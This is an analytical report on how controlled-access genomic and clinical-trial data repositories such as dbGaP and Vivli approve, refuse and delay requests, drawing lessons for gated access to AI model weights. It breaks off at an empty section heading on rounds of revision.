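# Approval rates, delays and paperwork in controlled-access research data, and what they predict for gated AI model weights

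## How a request for controlled data is made and decided

Controlled access means releasing data only to applicants who have signed conditions and whom a reviewer has approved for a stated use. Research funders and statistical agencies use it for records that are useful to researchers but reveal too much to publish. A central example in genetics is the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP), through which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) shares human genetic data. Much of this data is individual-level, meaning that one person's genetic variants or DNA sequence are stored with that person's diagnoses and measurements. Some writers on AI policy now want similar controls on access to risky AI models, and they cite dbGaP as a practice to draw on.

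### Why NIH does not simply post the data

Removing the names from genetic records does not make them anonymous, because anyone holding a record can compare it with public sources and may work out whose it is. *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* describes how researchers used genealogical databases to link a surname to an individual's genome. By August 2014, when NIH issued its current Genomic Data Sharing Policy, researchers had also deduced identities from aggregate, supposedly anonymous collections such as the 1,000 Genomes Project, according to The Scientist's *NIH Issues Genomic Data Sharing Rules*. An identified record can expose disease risk, ancestry and family relationships, including information about relatives who never joined a study.

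Participants may withdraw their consent, and their institution may then ask NIH to remove their records, but NIH (2014) acknowledged in the policy that it cannot retrieve some of the data it has already distributed. It also expected the risk of re-identification to rise as genomic technology and analytical methods improved.

Controlled access rests on recipients' promises, mainly that they will use the data only for research that the participants' consent allows. Under NIH's Data Use Certification, which every applicant signs, recipients also agree not to identify or contact participants or their families unless an ethics board has specifically approved it. They may not generate facial images or similar information that would identify participants, sell the data, or share them with anyone outside the approved request without NIH's written permission. A federal Certificate of Confidentiality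 bars them from disclosing identifiable information in legal proceedings without the participant's consent. NIH publishes each successful applicant's name, institution and approved use, so participants can see who is working with data from their study and why.

Under a policy proposed by NIH (2025), staff at a controlled-access repository would have to review requests before releasing any data. The repository would also have to authenticate requesters' identities, restrict sharing with certain countries and apply a recognised security standard. A repository that only asks users to register would not qualify. Institutions could post human genomic data openly only if participants had explicitly consented to that and a review had found the risk very low, or if federal law or an international agreement required or authorised it.

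### How consent becomes a rule

Before anyone applies for a dataset, the institution that submits it reads the original consent forms and certifies to NIH which uses they permit. Each resulting restriction is called a data use limitation, and NIH's *Standard Data Use Limitations* (2016) gives submitters standard wording in four categories. "General Research Use" adds no restriction beyond the signed agreement. "Health/Medical/Biomedical" rules out the study of population origins or ancestry. "Disease-specific" requires that the research relate to a named disease, and "Other" allows custom text. Submitters can attach further conditions, for example that applicants obtain local ethics approval, publish their results or supply a letter of collaboration from the original investigators. *Consent Codes*, a study of such conditions, gives the example of participants who agreed to share their data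 only with not-for-profit organisations, a condition NIH labels "not-for-profit use only".

People in one study often consented to different uses of their data, so dbGaP divides them into non-overlapping consent groups, and NIH grants access to each group separately. A researcher who wants data on every participant needs approval for every group.

### One request from start to finish

Take an invented case. A university geneticist wants data from a heart study with two consent groups. Members of the first agreed to health research in general, while members of the second agreed only to heart-disease research by not-for-profit organisations. Her request passes through these stages:

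| Stage | What goes in | Who decides | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Her post and her NIH account | Her institution, under NIH's rules | The right to file a request |
| Application | Research plan, chosen consent groups, named staff, security attestation | The geneticist | A signed data access request |
| Institutional review | The signed request | The signing official | A co-signed request, or a return to her |
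| NIH review | The co-signed request and the data use limitations | The data access committee | Approval, return for revision, or rejection |
| Access | The approved data | The geneticist, within the signed terms | One year of research |
| Renewal or close-out | A progress report | The signing official and NIH | Another year, or deletion of the data |

The researcher may apply because she is a permanent employee at the level of a professor or senior researcher and oversees laboratory staff. Graduate students and postdoctoral fellows cannot submit requests, but they may use the data on a project that an eligible investigator oversees, according to NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*. Her institution must also register her as a principal investigator in eRA Commons, NIH's grants system. Foreign organisations can register too, but since April 2025 NIH has refused access to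 institutions in "countries of concern", including China and Russia, according to its security standards for repositories (NIH, 2025).

The application form is short. The instructions for dbGaP allow 2,000 characters, around 300 words, for the research use statement, which describes what the applicant will do with the data, and 1,100 characters for a lay summary. The applicant also names her signing official, her collaborators at the university and a senior IT official who can vouch for the university's computer systems. If the submitter of a dataset required ethics approval, the application cannot proceed without the approval document. Since January 2025 applicants have also had to attest that the systems holding the data meet NIST SP 800-171, a federal cybersecurity standard that COGR, an association of US research institutions, describes as much stricter than NIH's earlier guidance. Collaborators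 at other universities have had to file their own requests, with the same title and research use statement. NIH (2026) has described a replacement system that would let them join the applicant's request.

Her request then goes automatically to the signing official, who usually works in the university's office of sponsored research and has the legal power to bind the university. By co-signing, the official vouches that the project complies with the law and university policy, and that the departments responsible for human subjects and IT have reviewed the relevant rules and agree with them. The official also certifies on the university's behalf that the geneticist is in good standing, with no known sanctions against her. An official who is not satisfied sends the request back.

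NIH reviews the request only at this stage, through a data access committee, which decides whether to grant access to controlled data. Shabani, Knoppers and Borry (2015), in *From the principles of genomic data sharing*, found that such committees are usually independent bodies, so individual researchers don't make the decision. At NIH the members are federal employees with relevant expertise. Each dataset has its own committee, so several committees may review one project.

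The committee mainly compares the research use statement with the data use limitations. If the geneticist proposes to look for variants linked to heart failure, her plan fits both consent groups. A plan to study diabetes would fit only the first group, and a study of the participants' ancestry would fit neither. If she worked for a pharmaceutical company, she could not get the second group's data whatever she proposed. The committee also checks that the request complies with NIH policy and any requirements specific to the dataset. It may ask questions if her intent is unclear or if the research could harm a group of people, for instance by stigmatising them. In its published account of this review, NIH mentions no separate inquiry into the applicant's history or motives, though the committee has the university's certification on those points.

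Three outcomes are possible:

- **Approved.** She receives an email with instructions for getting the data.
- **Returned for revision.** The request was incomplete or unclear, and she may correct it and send it in again.
- **Rejected.** The committee gives a reason, which may be a conflict with the data use limitations or something as small as a wrongly named official, and she may change the request and resubmit.

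A rejection therefore applies only to one version of a request and does not bar the requester from submitting another. However, the Data Use Certification gives NIH broader power to refuse a request or end a project that could seriously harm participants, their communities or national security, "or for any reason at NIH's discretion".

Approval lasts one year. The geneticist, the staff and trainees she supervises on the project, and the IT official all become approved users, bound by the same terms. She needs a new request for a new research question and an amendment to add a dataset. If she moves to another university, she must close the project and apply again from there. She must report any breach of the terms, which NIH calls a data management incident, within 24 hours of identifying it and follow up with a written account within three business days. NIH can respond to a breach by cutting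 off her access to all its controlled genomic data.

The terms also cover what approved users make from the data. In *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025), NIH classed generative AI models that these users train on controlled data, including the models' parameters, as derivatives of those data. Until NIH issues further guidance, users may share such models only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they may not keep the models after the project closes.

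Before the year ends, she chooses between renewal and close-out. On either form she must report publications, presentations, intellectual property and any incidents, and the signing official must review it. At close-out she must destroy her copies of the data and the official verifies the deletion, although the university may keep a minimal encrypted set to support published results. Much of this oversight relies on users' self-reporting. The US Government Accountability Office has recommended that NIH monitor compliance proactively, and NIH cited this recommendation as one of its reasons for its 2025 policy proposal.

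### The same gate for model weights

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, stress that developers cannot recall published weights and that users can remove the built-in safeguards with further training. A weight tier is a level of access that gives a model's weights only to applicants who meet set conditions. It lies between open download and hosted access, in which users send queries to a model that stays on the developer's servers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) sets out such a range for biological models. Özcan and colleagues would reserve downloads of some frontier models for credentialed researchers, and they name dbGaP and UK Biobank, a British health research database, as practices to draw on. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A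 Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, sort tools into four levels of risk. Anyone could have the full model at the lowest level, but a user at the highest would need a specific project that requires it. The developer might verify the project through grant documents or a colleague at the same institution. They too cite the rules for human genome data as a precedent. An applicant to the top tier would supply much the same things as the geneticist, namely an identity, an institution, a stated project and a promise not to pass the copy on. NIH has had a controlled tier for genomic data since 2007, so there is a record of how such a system works in practice.

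### Screening and friction

The question to put to that record is whether the process keeps out people who would misuse the data or mainly slows down everyone else. Screening means admitting likely misusers at a lower rate than legitimate applicants. In symbols, a process screens if

P(granted | applicant would misuse the data) < P(granted | applicant would not).

A misuser here is anyone who would break the conditions of access, through malice or carelessness. Friction is the time, effort and uncertainty that the process imposes on applicants, whether or not it screens them. A committee that decided every request at random would impose plenty of friction without screening for misusers. A quick check against a list of past violators might screen out a few misusers with almost no friction.

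The process can deter people from applying. Someone planning to re-identify participants may decide not to apply after learning that NIH will publish the name and project of every approved applicant. A legitimate researcher at a small college may also not apply, because nobody there can attest that the college meets the security standard. Approval rates don't include either person, since they never file a request.

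Controlled access can be measured by approvals, time, effort and misuse. The approval rate is the number of requests granted divided by the number received, but the result depends on whether one counts requests, projects or users. If the geneticist is granted data from one consent group and refused data from the other, half her requests have succeeded, but her project has data and she is an approved user. Time is measured from submission to either the decision or the arrival of the data, and effort is the hours and money that applicants and their institutions spend. Both measure the burden of getting access but don't show how well committees screen applicants. Misuse is the measure closest to the purpose of controlled access, but the available count includes only recorded incidents among approved users. It misses any misuse that a committee prevented by refusing a request, and any breach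 by an approved user that nobody noticed or reported.

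## How often committees approve requests and why they refuse

Data access committees approve most requests. Published approval rates for genomic data and publicly funded cancer trials range from 78% to 100%. Platforms that share drug companies' trial data have lower rates, as low as 47% at Vivli, where researchers withdraw many requests. The rates are hard to compare because committees differ in what they count as a request and which ones they exclude.

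### Published approval rates

The earliest detailed record comes from the committee of the Genetic Association Information Network (GAIN). The committee controlled access to data from six genome-wide association studies, which search many people's genomes for variants linked to a disease. *A Mechanism for Controlled Access to GWAS Data* covers the committee's work from June 2007 through 2011. Just over half of the proposed uses concerned the traits and diseases GAIN had set out to study. Other applicants wanted to develop new methods or use GAIN participants as a comparison group in their own studies.

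Reviewers at the National Cancer Institute (NCI), part of NIH, ran a lighter check on requests for data from two large screening trials. PLCO tested screening for prostate, lung, colorectal and ovarian cancer, and NLST compared two kinds of lung scan. *Data sharing in clinical trials* (Zhu, Pinsky and colleagues, 2017) reports that reviewers asked whether a proposal was clear and whether the available data could answer its question. They did not assess the proposal's scientific merit or methods, or look for duplicate projects.

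The International Cancer Genome Consortium (ICGC), which collects tumour genomes from research teams in many countries, made a compliance office responsible for reviewing access requests. *Data Sharing in the Post-Genomic World* (Joly, Dove and colleagues, 2012) covers the office's first two years. The newest figure for NIH as a whole comes from *Human Genomic Data* (2025), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. It covers one year of requests to NIH's restricted-access repositories.

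| Data requested | Period | Unit counted | Received | Approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIN studies | June 2007 to 2011 | Project requests | 945 | 749 | 79% |
| PLCO trial | November 2012 to October 2016 | Requests | 215 | 199 | 93% |
| NLST trial | November 2012 to October 2016 | Requests | 240 | 214 | 89% |
| ICGC genomes | July 2010 to June 2012 | Projects | 19 decided | 19 | 100% |
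| NIH restricted repositories | Fiscal year 2023 | Requests | About 47,200 | About 36,800 | About 78% |

The consortium recorded no rejections, but it did not count the times its office told applicants to resubmit forms with inaccurate or ambiguous information. GAIN's committee may have refused fewer than 21% of requests, because the 196 without an approval could include some that applicants abandoned or that were still under review.

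The high approval rates for the cancer trials may partly reflect who applied. A third of the approved PLCO projects came from NCI researchers or people at the trial's own screening centres, who already had a good idea of what the data could show. The share for NLST was 18%, and its approval rate was slightly lower. Companies led another 22% of the approved NLST projects, mostly to develop software that finds tumours in scans, so commercial applicants could also succeed.

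The approval standard may have changed even though GAIN's rate and the NIH-wide rate, more than a decade apart, are almost identical. GAIN counted projects, while GAO counted requests, and one project may involve many requests. The NIH total may also include annual renewals, which are probably easier to get. If half of the 47,200 requests were renewals and committees approved 95% of those, they approved only 61% of new requests.

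Some NIH totals count only approved requests, so they don't show what share of all requests committees approved. NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* reports 42,292 approved requests up to July 2018. *DbGaP data access requests* reviewed 2,724 requests that committees had approved between June 2007 and August 2010, and found a wide range of research by investigators at universities, government bodies, non-profits and companies.

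### How the same files give different rates

ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com is a site through which drug companies share patient-level data from their trials. Its *Metrics* page gives counts for every stage of the process, covering the 757 proposals submitted between May 2013 and April 2024. A secretariat checks that a proposal meets the basic requirements, then an independent panel reviews it. If the panel approves, the researcher and the company must sign a data sharing agreement before anyone prepares the data.

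| Stage | Proposals entering | Turned down | Requester dropped out | Still in process | Proposals passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements check | 757 | 26 | 134 | 4 | 593 |
| Independent panel | 593 | 91 | 17 | 1 | 484 |
| Data sharing agreement | 484 | 0 | 64 | 36 | 384 |
| Data preparation | 384 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 374 |

Requesters dropped out by withdrawing, by not replying or, in four cases, by declining the agreement.

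Researchers submitted 757 proposals, and the panel approved 484 of them, or 64%. The approval rate is 84% if it includes only the 575 proposals that the panel either approved or turned down. By the time of the count, researchers had received data for 374 proposals, or 49% of those submitted. An accurate report could therefore give a success rate of 49%, 64% or 84%, depending on which proposals it counts and whether success means approval or receiving data.

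Refusals account for less of the gap than dropouts do. The secretariat and the panel turned down 117 proposals, including some that the panel advised the researcher to resubmit, while requesters dropped out of 222. Some requesters may have changed their plans or found data elsewhere, and others may have given up on the process. An approval rate doesn't show how many did each.

An earlier count across three trial platforms, including this one and the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) project, shows the same spread. Researchers had submitted 234 proposals. According to Applied Clinical Trials' *Duke Clinical Research Institute Announces Study*, 177 met the initial requirements, and review panels rejected only 6.8% of the proposals that reached them. But researchers completed data sharing agreements for only 113, or 48% of the original total. Zhu and colleagues summarise the same count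 as 154 approvals, or 66%.

Vivli, which hosts trial data from 59 companies and other contributors, had received 2,233 requests by 1 October 2026. It lists 1,054 as approved, 281 as denied, 865 as withdrawn by the researcher and 228 as in progress. Approvals make up 47% of all requests and 79% of those approved or denied. The four counts add up to 195 more than the total, so some requests must be counted more than once, and both percentages are approximate. One likely reason for the overlap is that a request can cover trials from several companies and get a different answer from each.

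Both of Vivli's approval rates have fallen. In November 2022, Clinical Research News' *Vivli To Expand Due To New Data-Sharing Policy Affecting NIH-Funded Research* (2022) reported about 621 requests, 342 approvals and 62 denials. Approvals were 55% of all requests and 85% of those approved or denied. Subtracting these figures from the 2026 totals leaves roughly 1,600 later requests, with 712 approvals and 219 denials, which lowers the two approval rates to 44% and 76%. Companies may have become stricter, or newer applicants may be asking for data that the platform cannot supply. Vivli's reasons for denial, discussed below, somewhat support the second explanation.

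### Requests, projects and resubmissions

At NIH the choice of unit matters even more, because each consent group needs its own request. Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning NIH's existing data use restrictions to the GA4GH DUO standard*, counted about 3,600 such groups in dbGaP. A researcher who combines a dozen studies can therefore need dozens of requests for what she considers one project.

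GAO reports 47,200 requests for 2023, but NIH estimated in February 2026 that dbGaP receives only 4,430 a year, from 1,123 investigators who file about four each. NIH's estimate is a two-year average, and demand has fallen since its previous estimate, when it assumed ten requests per investigator. Even so, the gap is tenfold, probably because the two figures use different units. GAO's figure covers 21 repositories and may include each consent group and annual renewal as a separate request.

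Suppose an investigator files four requests for one project and each has a 78% chance of approval. If the decisions were independent, her chances would be

P(all four granted) = 0.78⁴ ≈ 37%

P(at least one granted) = 1 − 0.22⁴ ≈ 99.8%

If a project makes four requests, each with an independent 78% chance of approval, it will almost certainly get some data but has less than a four in ten chance of getting everything it asked for. The lower figure matters more for a project that needs all its datasets to reach a useful sample size. Real decisions aren't independent, because the same research statement accompanies every request and a mistake in it could get all four refused. If all four requests always succeeded or failed together, both figures would be 78%.

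Resubmissions can also lower the measured approval rate. Suppose 100 researchers apply, and a committee approves 80 applications, returns 20 for a missing signature, and later approves the corrected versions. Every researcher has succeeded, but counting each version separately gives 100 approvals out of 120, or 83%. Since NIH lets rejected applicants resubmit, some of its recorded rejections may be early versions of requests that it later approved.

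### Grounds for refusal

NIH lists the three most common reasons for rejecting a request: the letter from the applicant's ethics board doesn't meet the dataset's requirements, the research use statement conflicts with the data use limitations, or the form contains personnel errors. Such errors include naming the applicant as the signing official, leaving out the IT director, listing collaborators from another institution, and giving a personal email address for an official.

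These reasons fall into three groups, according to what the applicant would have to change. Clerical refusals are about the form or its attachments, which she can fix without altering the research. Consent-related refusals happen when the research doesn't match what participants agreed to, so she must change the project or choose other data. Character-related refusals would be about the applicant herself, for example because of a false identity, a past breach or a suspicion that she means to misuse the data.

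None of NIH's three common reasons for refusing a request is about the applicant's character. Personnel errors are clerical, and a defective ethics letter usually is too, although the requirement for a letter may come from the original consent. A conflict with the data use limitations is consent-related. Committees may occasionally refuse someone over character, since a list of common reasons would leave out rare ones, but a typical rejected applicant has made a mistake on the form or picked the wrong dataset.

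Trial platforms also refuse requests when reviewers judge that the proposed aims aren't feasible with the available data. Zhu and colleagues name this as the main reason for refusals in the PLCO and NLST trials. These refusals may save researchers from wasted work, but they don't protect participants.

Vivli's *Reasons for Denial* lists refused proposals by title. As of April 2026, about 40 entries are for requests outside the relevant company's data sharing policy, and about 25 are for requests that needed data the trials had not collected. More than 70 are for data the company could not share because of legal, contractual or consent provisions, and Roche made about half of those refusals. In other entries, the company lacked the legal authority to provide the data. Even a trustworthy applicant could do little about most of these problems.

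Each entry records one company's refusal, so the list overstates the number of failed projects. One lymphoma study appears twice because Boehringer Ingelheim had not collected the necessary data and GSK could not legally share its own.

Only three entries are listed under commercial or litigious aims, a category that also requires the request to be out of scope. ClinicalStudyDataRequest.com turned down two of its 757 proposals over a conflict of interest or a competitive risk. These refusals are the closest either platform's counts come to a judgement about motives. They mainly concern whether the requester might compete with the company or sue it, so they protect the company at least as much as the patients.

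In one refusal on Vivli's list, Boehringer Ingelheim declined a proposal to measure the re-identification risk of anonymised trial datasets that were already public. Such a study could help data holders fix weaknesses, but its methods could also help attackers find them. The recorded reason was that the proposal fell outside the company's data sharing policy. The entry does not show whether anyone considered the risk of helping attackers.

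### Rules that exclude people before review

NIH's approval rates leave out the graduate students and postdoctoral fellows whom its rules bar from applying. A postdoc with her own research idea needs a supervisor willing to file the request and take responsibility for the data. If she can't find one and doesn't apply, the rates don't count her. Some ineligible people apply anyway, and NIH rejects their requests under the personnel error "requestor is not the PI," so the record can show an exclusion based on status as a paperwork mistake.

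According to Yale School of Public Health's *Yale University Open Data Access (YODA)*, the YODA project will not approve requests made for litigation or commercial interests, and the principal investigator must belong to an institution. A lawyer or company employee who reads these rules has little reason to apply. The rule on purpose stops applicants who hide theirs only if a reviewer finds out.

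NIH's largest exclusion is based on location. In fiscal year 2023, researchers in "countries of concern" filed about 7% of requests, or roughly 3,300, nearly all from China. The US Department of Justice also puts Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela in this group. NIH officials told GAO that committees weighed the same considerations for foreign and domestic requests, and the approval rate for countries of concern was similar to everyone else's. In April 2024, NIH told its committees to reject all new requests from these countries, though for a time they could still approve renewals. A year later, NIH barred institutions there completely.

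NIH gave GAO several reasons for the 2024 order. A small number of requests had raised doubts about their legitimacy or the requesters' identities. Checking every request from these countries took too much work, because more than 2,500 arrived in an average year. NIH also expected to reject many of them after review, because it doubted that the institutions could meet its terms. It also wanted to avoid approving projects that new national security rules might soon force it to cut off.

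Committees approved about 78% of these requests in 2023, which is hard to reconcile with the expectation of many rejections. Either NIH's concerns were new or the ordinary review had not been checking for them. When NIH began to worry about who was asking, it adopted a rule based on the applicant's address, which a clerk could apply, instead of having committees examine each applicant more closely. The rule blocks all researchers in China, honest or not, and does nothing about dishonest applicants elsewhere.

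After an exclusion, the approval rate depends on whether the excluded institutions keep applying, even though they get no data either way. If committees had rejected every request from countries of concern in 2023 and treated the rest as before, NIH's overall rate would have dropped from 78% to about 73%. Once institutions in those countries stopped applying, their requests would drop out of the denominator and the rate would return to 78%.

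### How committees reach a decision

Little has been published about how committees work. In *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2024) surveyed 35 members of genomic data access committees around the world between March and June 2022. Of these members, 37% said the full committee reviewed each request, 52% said a few colleagues did, and 11% said a single member did. These percentages are only a rough guide because the sample is small and some respondents came from a working group led by three of the researchers.

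Committees also differ in how much agreement they need. Of the respondents, 41% required unanimity, 41% required a majority vote, and 15% left the final decision to the chair. These rules could affect approval rates a good deal, even among committees whose members are equally cautious. If five members voted independently and each had a 95% chance of favouring a request, a majority would approve it 99.9% of the time, but all five would agree only 77% of the time. Real members discuss cases and persuade each other, which would narrow the gap.

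Members also differ in what they read before deciding. The survey found that 63% always or often consult the original consent form, while 37% rarely or never do. A committee that doesn't read the form will repeat any mistake the submitting institution made when turning it into a data use limitation. Members who read the same text may still disagree, and 29% named differing interpretations of the data-sharing terms as a common cause of delay.

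Some committees do look at the applicant. When asked what commonly delays a review, 34% of respondents mentioned verifying the researcher's identity and good faith, and 23% mentioned checking that the institution was legitimate, while 71% mentioned missing or incomplete information. This is consistent with NIH's list of reasons, where problems with the form are also prominent. The survey does not show how often an identity check led to refusal.

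Most respondents' committees had written operating procedures, but 71% of members said committee service was not part of their job description. People who fit reviews around other work seem unlikely to investigate an applicant's background in any depth. They can more easily compare a short research statement with a short restriction, and software can do this too.

### What happens when software makes the comparison

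The Broad Institute, a genomics research centre in Massachusetts, built the Data Use Oversight System (DUOS) to help committees compare consent forms with research statements. Lawson, its product manager, argues in *Expediting scientific discovery by streamlining data access with DUOS* that the two use such different language that committees struggle to compare them, and that fear of liability then leads committees to share too little.

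DUOS uses a standard vocabulary, the Data Use Ontology, which has 18 terms. Five describe permitted research, such as general, health-related or disease-specific research, and 13 add conditions. Each dataset is labelled with the terms that match its participants' consent, and each request with those that match the proposed project. The software then checks whether the project is within what the dataset's terms permit. *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* (Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a health project and a dataset open to general research. Health research is a subcategory of general research, so DUOS finds a match and suggests approval to the committee, which makes the decision.

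*Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight* (2021) tested the system on selected datasets from the Broad Institute's repository. The researchers could express 118 of 123 data use limitations (96%) and all 52 research proposals in the standard terms. The software's decision matched the committee's in every case. Rahimzadeh and colleagues report 51 matches in 51 requests.

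If the software and the committee differed on one request in a hundred, the software would still get a perfect score on 51 requests about 60% of the time. A program that approved everything would have matched the ICGC office perfectly, so agreement is informative only if the committee refused a fair number of the test cases. Lawson writes that his team is still working to bring the algorithm's decisions closer to committees' decisions.

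The method would cover most of NIH's data. Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues tried to translate 3,575 data use limitations from dbGaP into the standard terms and succeeded with 93%. Another 3% fitted only in part. Many of the rest specified a field of research, such as ageing or the human microbiome, where the vocabulary requires a disease. Others covered a loose group of disorders. A person still has to interpret these restrictions.

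Their count also helps to explain why approval rates are high. Around 1,400 of the consent groups allow general research, and about 800 more allow any health, medical or biomedical research. Together these make up roughly six in ten groups. Almost any medical researcher who fills in the form correctly will satisfy their consent terms, unless a further condition applies.

According to Rahimzadeh and colleagues, a committee must decide whether the use is appropriate, whether the requester is qualified and permitted to have the data, and whether the project has the necessary ethical and regulatory approvals. DUOS's matching algorithm checks only the use. If it still agrees with the committee on every request in the sample, the checks on the requester and the project did not change any outcome. Reviewers may have looked and found nothing wrong, unsuitable applicants may have already dropped out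 or failed an earlier check, or nobody may have looked very hard. The validation results don't show which explanation is correct.

The result suggests that human reviewers add little when they only compare a request's purpose with the data's restrictions. To be useful, they would have to handle cases that the coded terms do not capture. Rahimzadeh and colleagues want people to concentrate on unusual uses, on applicants without institutional credentials, such as citizen scientists, and on projects that might harm a community. Reviewers would need to know something about the applicant or the likely effects of the research to judge these cases.

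The committee members interviewed in *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators* unanimously rejected full automation, and one insisted that "there always needs to be that human element". They doubted that software could judge sensitive projects, which they thought required understanding the ethical, legal and social setting in which the data were collected. Some said they ask requesters to clarify a study's purpose or justify needing a particular dataset. The 2022 survey found somewhat more openness to automatic decisions. Only 23% of respondents had no interest at all, although 46% were interested but unsure how such a system would work.

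Lawson, Ghanaim and colleagues plan to automate decisions on requests for the least restricted datasets first, beginning with those open to general research. This makes sense for respecting consent, since these datasets have few conditions to get wrong. It is less clearly a good way to prevent misuse, because a genome released for any kind of research can identify the person it came from just as well as one released only for cancer research. If software approves requests for such data on the stated purpose alone, someone else will have to check who is asking.

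## How long approval takes and where the time goes

Committees that publish their decision times typically decide on a request for genomic or cohort data in one to four weeks. Researchers requesting such data usually report waiting two to six months, and those on UK studies that link several national health datasets have waited from about one year to more than three. Much of the difference arises because committees measure from receiving a request to deciding on it, while researchers measure from starting the form to receiving the data.

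### The parts of the wait

The total wait is the sum of its parts, with the review counted once for every round:

T = P + S + nR + (n − 1)V + C + D

Here P is the time spent preparing the request, S is the time for the institution's sign-off, including any ethics review, and R is the time for one committee review, including queueing. The request goes through n rounds, and each revision takes the applicant time V. C is the time to agree a contract, and D is the time to deliver the data. At dbGaP the applicant accepts the conditions as part of the request, so C is close to zero. Drug companies' trial platforms and many cohort studies sign an agreement only after approval.

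Suppose the geneticist applying for heart data spends two weeks preparing her application, her university takes four weeks to sign it, the committee takes two weeks to review it, and the data arrive a week later. She waits nine weeks, and the committee has the request for only two of them. If the committee returns the form once, and she needs three weeks to correct it and get it signed again before a second two-week review, she waits 14 weeks, though the committee can still truthfully report a review time of two weeks.

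Most applicants probably need only one round. The approval rate across NIH was 78% in 2023. If every submission had that chance of approval and everyone resubmitted until they succeeded, applicants would need about 1.3 rounds on average (1/0.78). Revision therefore adds little to the typical wait, though it adds a lot for applicants who have to resubmit.

### Committee clocks and applicant clocks

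*A Mechanism for Controlled Access to GWAS Data* reports that the GAIN committee's median time from receiving a request to approving it fell from 14 days in 2007 to 8 days in 2011.

Dementias Platform UK gives researchers remote access to data from 42 studies of patients and the general population, and each study's own committee decides on access. *The Dementias Platform UK (DPUK) Data Portal* (Bauermeister, Orton and colleagues, 2020) reports a median decision time of 28 days, which meets the platform's target, and a mean of 40 days. The mean is higher because a minority of decisions take much longer.

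Some requests never get a decision because DPUK closes them after 200 days without a response from the committee or the applicant. This happened to 78 (21%) of the 377 requests that committees considered. Committees had approved or declined another 270. If the published median of 28 days covers only those 270, including the closed requests would raise it to the time by which 64% of the 270 had an answer.

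Applicants report longer waits. In October and November 2010, the International Genetic Epidemiology Society asked its members how long it took them to complete their first dbGaP application and receive the data. Of the 80 who had used dbGaP, 37.5% said less than three months and 37.5% said three to four months, according to *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing*. The rest waited longer or did not answer.

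A cancer research group at the University of California, Santa Cruz, reports similar times. It applies for data often because it compares children's tumours with more than 11,000 others, nearly all from public repositories. *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data* (Learned, Durbin and colleagues, 2019) puts a straightforward application at two to three months and a complicated one at up to six. BioData Catalyst, an NIH-funded platform for heart, lung and blood data, warns new users in *Understanding Access* that dbGaP project approval often takes two to six months.

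| Source | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Mechanism for Controlled Access to GWAS Data* | Committee receives the request | Approval | Median 14 days in 2007, 8 days in 2011 |
| Bauermeister and colleagues | Committee receives the request | Decision | Median 28 days, mean 40 |
| *Practical Barriers and Ethical Challenges in Genetic Data Sharing* | Researcher begins the application | Data arrive | 37.5% under 3 months, 37.5% 3–4 months |
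| Learned and colleagues | Researcher applies | Approval | 2–3 months, up to 6 |
| BioData Catalyst | Researcher sets up a project | Approval | 2–6 months |

The GAIN figures and the survey can be roughly compared because they cover nearly the same years. The typical survey respondent waited at least three months, and a review of 8 to 14 days would make up no more than about 15% of that. The true share may be higher, since some respondents will have applied to slower committees than GAIN's. Even so, instant decisions would not have saved most respondents much time unless their committee was one of the slower ones.

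Inexperience with the forms does not seem to explain the gap either. Thirty respondents had applied more than once, and their most recent waits were not noticeably different from the first-time waits.

Revisions can widen the gap, depending on how a committee counts them. If a committee returns a request after 8 days, waits 30 days for the correction and approves it 8 days later, it could record one request that took 46 days or two that took 8 days each.

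### Before the committee sees the request

Much of the waiting happens inside the applicant's own institution. The best evidence for this is a set of 43 public comments on dbGaP that NIH (2017) collected from researchers, companies and universities. The commenters chose to write in, so their accounts show what can go wrong but not how often.

Getting an account in NIH's grants system can take a newcomer four weeks, according to the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton. If a dataset requires approval from a local ethics board, that can take longer. Edwin Silverman, of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, described boards that took months to conclude that research on de-identified data did not count as human subjects research.

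Institutions handle ethics review very differently. Of the 80 dbGaP users in the 2010 survey, 13 went through a full review, 30 went through a faster one, and 28 had a waiver or worked somewhere that did not require approval. Practice also varies between countries. *User journeys in cross-European secondary use of health data* describes a separate ethics application in Norway and a combined one in France, while ethics committees in Finland and Denmark had no direct part in such projects.

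The researcher then needs signatures. Most survey respondents found it easy to identify a signing official, but 14 of the 80 did not, and the problem was more common in Europe and at research institutes. Two people got their university's president to sign. In its 2017 comment to NIH, Harvard University said that only the official named on a request could open it. If that person was away or had left, the researcher had to recall the request and send it to someone else. Learned and colleagues report that at Santa Cruz the university's lawyers also review the terms.

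Staff changes can restart parts of the process. The Center for Genomic Regulation in Barcelona told NIH that it took a month to register a new IT director. Repositive, a British company, spent a couple of months in 2015 getting access to data that were open to general research. When the employee in charge left, his successor had to close the project and apply again, which took about another month.

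The security standard that NIH introduced in January 2025 has added a delay with no fixed length. In October 2025, Wake Forest University's medical research institute paused access to dbGaP and other controlled repositories while it added the 110 controls that the standard requires, according to Wake Forest CTSI's *Important Update on NIH Data Access and Security Compliance* (2025). At the University of California, San Diego, the office that signs requests will not approve new or renewed requests until the applicant's computer systems comply. The university's request form, *NIH/NCBI dbGaP Data Access Requests*, suggests that applicants may want to wait until then to apply.

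A committee's recorded review time would not include such a pause, because the request has not yet reached the committee. Unlike a delay over a missing signature, this one may do some screening, since it holds back institutions that are more likely to leak data through carelessness. It also holds back careful researchers at those institutions. Lucina Uddin, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued in NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) that scientists in poorly resourced settings cannot easily meet the standard.

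### Rounds of revision

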